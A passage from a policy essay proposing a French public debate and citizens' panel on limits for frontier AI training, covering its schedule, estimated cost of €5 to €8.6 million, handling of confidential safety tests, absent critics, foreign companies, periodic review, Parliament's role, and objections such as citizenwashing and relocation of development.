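| 0 to 8 | File, expert studies, selection of the panel | About eight months for the first Penly debate, ten for the waste plan |
| 8 to 13 | Open meetings | Limit of four months for projects and six for national plans, before any extension |
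| 9 to 13 | Panel | End-of-life convention, December 2022 to April 2023 |
| 15 | Closing report | Two months after the Gravelines debate |
| 18 | Reasoned reply | Three-month legal deadline |
| 30 | First review | Review after one year in Paris |

Starting after the spring 2027 presidential election would be better, because a new government might not keep its predecessor's promises. If the government referred the question in September 2027, it would reply in March 2029.

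French budgets suggest a cost of roughly €5 million to €8.6 million.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | €1.2 million | €2 million | Waste plan, 2025–26; first Penly debate |
| Panel of 150 | €3.1 million | €5.9 million | Two-thirds of the cost of the end-of-life convention; full cost of the climate convention |
| Expert studies | €0.5 million | €0.5 million | Assumption |
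| Follow-up with the panel | €0.15 million | €0.15 million | Budget planned after the end-of-life convention |
| Total | €4.95 million | €8.55 million | |

The CNDP's *Le budget du débat* (2023) lists €1.89 million of spending for the first Penly debate, plus about €0.1 million for the special commission's allowances and expenses. More than half of the €1.89 million went to logistics and meeting design.

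The panel costs more because the organisers have to house and feed 150 people from all over the country. According to the Sénat, travel, meals and hotels made up €1.5 million of the €4.7 million spent on the end-of-life convention. The CESE had expected that convention to cost €3.05 million. The low estimate assumes that holding six sessions instead of nine cuts costs proportionally, which is optimistic. The Sénat puts the climate convention at €5.9 million, but Giraudet and colleagues put it at €6.7 million, and using their figure would raise the total to about €9.4 million.

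A local panel would be far cheaper. The Grenoble conurbation spent about €0.5 million on a climate convention with 150 people in 2022, but residents of one city could hardly represent France on AI. In the example, the State pays for the deliberation. Companies may contribute through the debate fund created by the 2016 ordinance, but they cannot choose the contractors.

### Secrets, absent critics and foreign companies

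Organisers should settle how to handle secrets before the debate opens. In 2005, work to clarify the law on defence and trade secrets began only after the associations had walked out, according to the CNDP's *Lettre d'introduction au dossier* (2006). Sauvons le climat found the debates disappointing, but it counted the resulting procedure for handling secrets among the debates' few achievements.

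In the example, three experts with security clearance read the companies' confidential safety tests. One works for an outside evaluator that already has access inside an AI company, the critics choose another, and the CNDP chooses the third. They answer the panel's written questions, state publicly whether the companies' summaries are fair, and list the subjects they cannot discuss. The 2016 ordinance allows organisers to adapt a debate to protect secrets. People would still have to trust the three experts, but the associations that left in 2005 had asked for this kind of independent access. If a company refuses access, the file records the refusal, and the panel may treat the missing evidence as a reason to answer no.

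Some critics will stay away whatever the organisers do. People who want to stop frontier development may feel that a debate about conditions assumes development will continue. The organisers can still ask them for their terms before the referral, let them help choose experts, and pay for the counter-analysis without requiring its authors to attend. In 2005, groups that refused to attend still wrote stakeholder papers.

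The results must show when critics stayed away. Some associations boycotted the latest waste debate, yet Dumont and colleagues wrote that the full range of possible views had undoubtedly been expressed. Organisers cannot really know what absent people would have said. No French format has solved the problem of determined disruption either. Protesters at Cigéo blocked small meetings as well as large ones.

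The foreign companies that develop the most capable models can ignore a French invitation to take part. But the government can ask the EU to make the conditions binding on anyone who sells models in Europe, and ask the European Commission to publish its own reply to the debate. Organisers in other countries could put the same file and question to their own panels.

A company could still train a model beyond the limit in the United States, never sell it in Europe, and use it privately to build a more capable successor. The limit in the example is meant to prevent this. European rules on sales can make this strategy less profitable, but only the country where the training takes place can forbid it directly.

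### Keeping the answer up to date

By the time the government replies, companies may have found ways to reach the limit with much less computing power. The rule therefore keeps the panel's conditions in place until the next deliberation but lets officials lower the computing threshold at any time if they publish their reasons.

The first review comes a year after the reply, because the five-year cycle of the waste plan is too slow for AI. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, describes a precedent from Paris, where the city council adopted a bill on homelessness from the permanent citizens' assembly in July 2024 and promised to review progress after one year. In the AI example, panel members return for a weekend, hear from the guarantors and say whether the conditions still serve their purpose. The government must also hold an earlier review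 if a model passes the limit unexpectedly.

Some events will leave no time to consult citizens before acting. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that citizens set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials respected them. A citizens' panel could, for instance, let the government suspend a training run for 30 days and require a public explanation before any extension.

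A faster method is to consult people through AI itself. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

1. AI platforms ask huge numbers of users what they want from the technology, and produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Citizens' assemblies around the world ratify, change or replace the result.

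Each slower stage can correct the previous one. Landemore admits that AI models may reduce the world's moral diversity when they summarise opinions, and that a first draft based on platform users would have limited legitimacy. The first stage could warn a French government that opinions were changing, but its results would therefore be a poor reason to alter conditions that a panel had spent 18 days discussing.

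### Should Parliament decide instead?

Some elected politicians see participation schemes as a way of bypassing them. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, gave this reason for refusing to join Macron's National Council for Refoundation in 2022. The Senate's 2023 report likewise says that conventions must not replace national representation, but it recommends that Parliament itself call more of them, as parliaments do in most EU countries.

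In the example, Parliament still votes on the bill. Two proposed reforms would strengthen the link between citizens' conventions and Parliament. A proposal at the Assemblée nationale would define a convention as a panel that hears informed people with opposing views and whose recommendations go to parliamentary debate or a referendum. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à inscrire les conventions citoyennes* would let conventions introduce bills themselves.

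The Paris bill shows how citizens and elected politicians can work together. Chwalisz explains that members of the assembly, politicians and officials met three times to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures, and that opposition parties could attend throughout. The council then voted on the text. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes such assemblies, and a city has powers over homelessness policy that it lacks over frontier AI. The drafting meetings could also have filtered out ideas that officials disliked. But the members approved the final text unanimously, while the climate convention's members had no such check on the government's bill.

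### Can lay people judge the risk?

Sauvons le climat made one form of this objection when it complained about irrational fears in the 2019 waste debate. Xiyue objects more narrowly that an assembly should not diagnose a technical incident, because the work is urgent, requires specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. But Xiyue considers assemblies very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept.

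French panels have generally respected this distinction. The 2014 panel on Cigéo declined to judge the project's cost. The 20 people drawn by lot for the latest waste debate did address costs and financing, in a separate contribution written in November 2025. Dumont and colleagues, who ran the debate and so are not neutral judges of it, conclude that lay people can master a complex subject if the information is accessible and they have enough time.

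With AI, this distinction is harder to maintain because experts disagree so much about the size of the risk. Suppose the panel accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of a model. If one group of experts estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20, the panel's answer does not settle whether training may go ahead. The panel also has to decide who must prove what. It could say, for example, that a company may not continue until the CNDP's experts agree that the risk is below the limit. That is a choice about how cautious to be, and specialists have no more right to make it than anyone else.

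### Would it give companies cover?

Petit and Oleart call the Belgian panel on AI "citizenwashing", and Pièces et main d'œuvre has long argued that asking people to participate is a way of getting them to accept the technology. A company could use a public "yes, under conditions" to defend its plans for years, as Andra used the 2005–06 debate to defend burying nuclear waste.

The risk is greatest when companies run the process. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme on public input in 2023, says it fell far short of what the company could have supported. She still wants AI companies to host the first stage of her plan, because they can reach more people than any government. The UN would ensure that they do not end up owning the process. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council" to give the public a role in the documents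 that guide how models behave. Both ideas could improve the companies' rules, but the hosts of a consultation can influence its questions and summaries long before anyone else takes over.

In the French example, companies supply evidence and answer questions, but they do not choose the question under debate, the experts or the panel. The panel may also say no, which makes the debate less attractive to companies as publicity. If it says yes, its conditions are public, and the guarantors report on whether companies have met them. A company could still quote the "yes" and leave out the conditions, but journalists and opponents could easily look them up.

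### Would development simply move elsewhere?

Amodei opposes a general halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Companies could keep training models during a deliberation, so the deliberation itself would not create this risk. The risk would begin if France or the EU adopted a strict limit alone. Developers could then train their models elsewhere, and Europe would lose investment and influence without becoming much safer.

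*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this danger by proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would verify how each uses its chips. The plan answers the objection only if both governments want such an agreement and allow the inspections.

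A French panel could respond to this uncertainty with a conditional answer. It could ask for safety tests and outside access immediately, and for a ban on training beyond the limit once the United States and China accept an equivalent ban. France would then have a position to defend in negotiations without stopping its own developers first. People who think models beyond the limit are too dangerous for anyone to build would find this answer too weak, and they should be able to argue in the same debate that France ought to refuse such models whatever other countries do.
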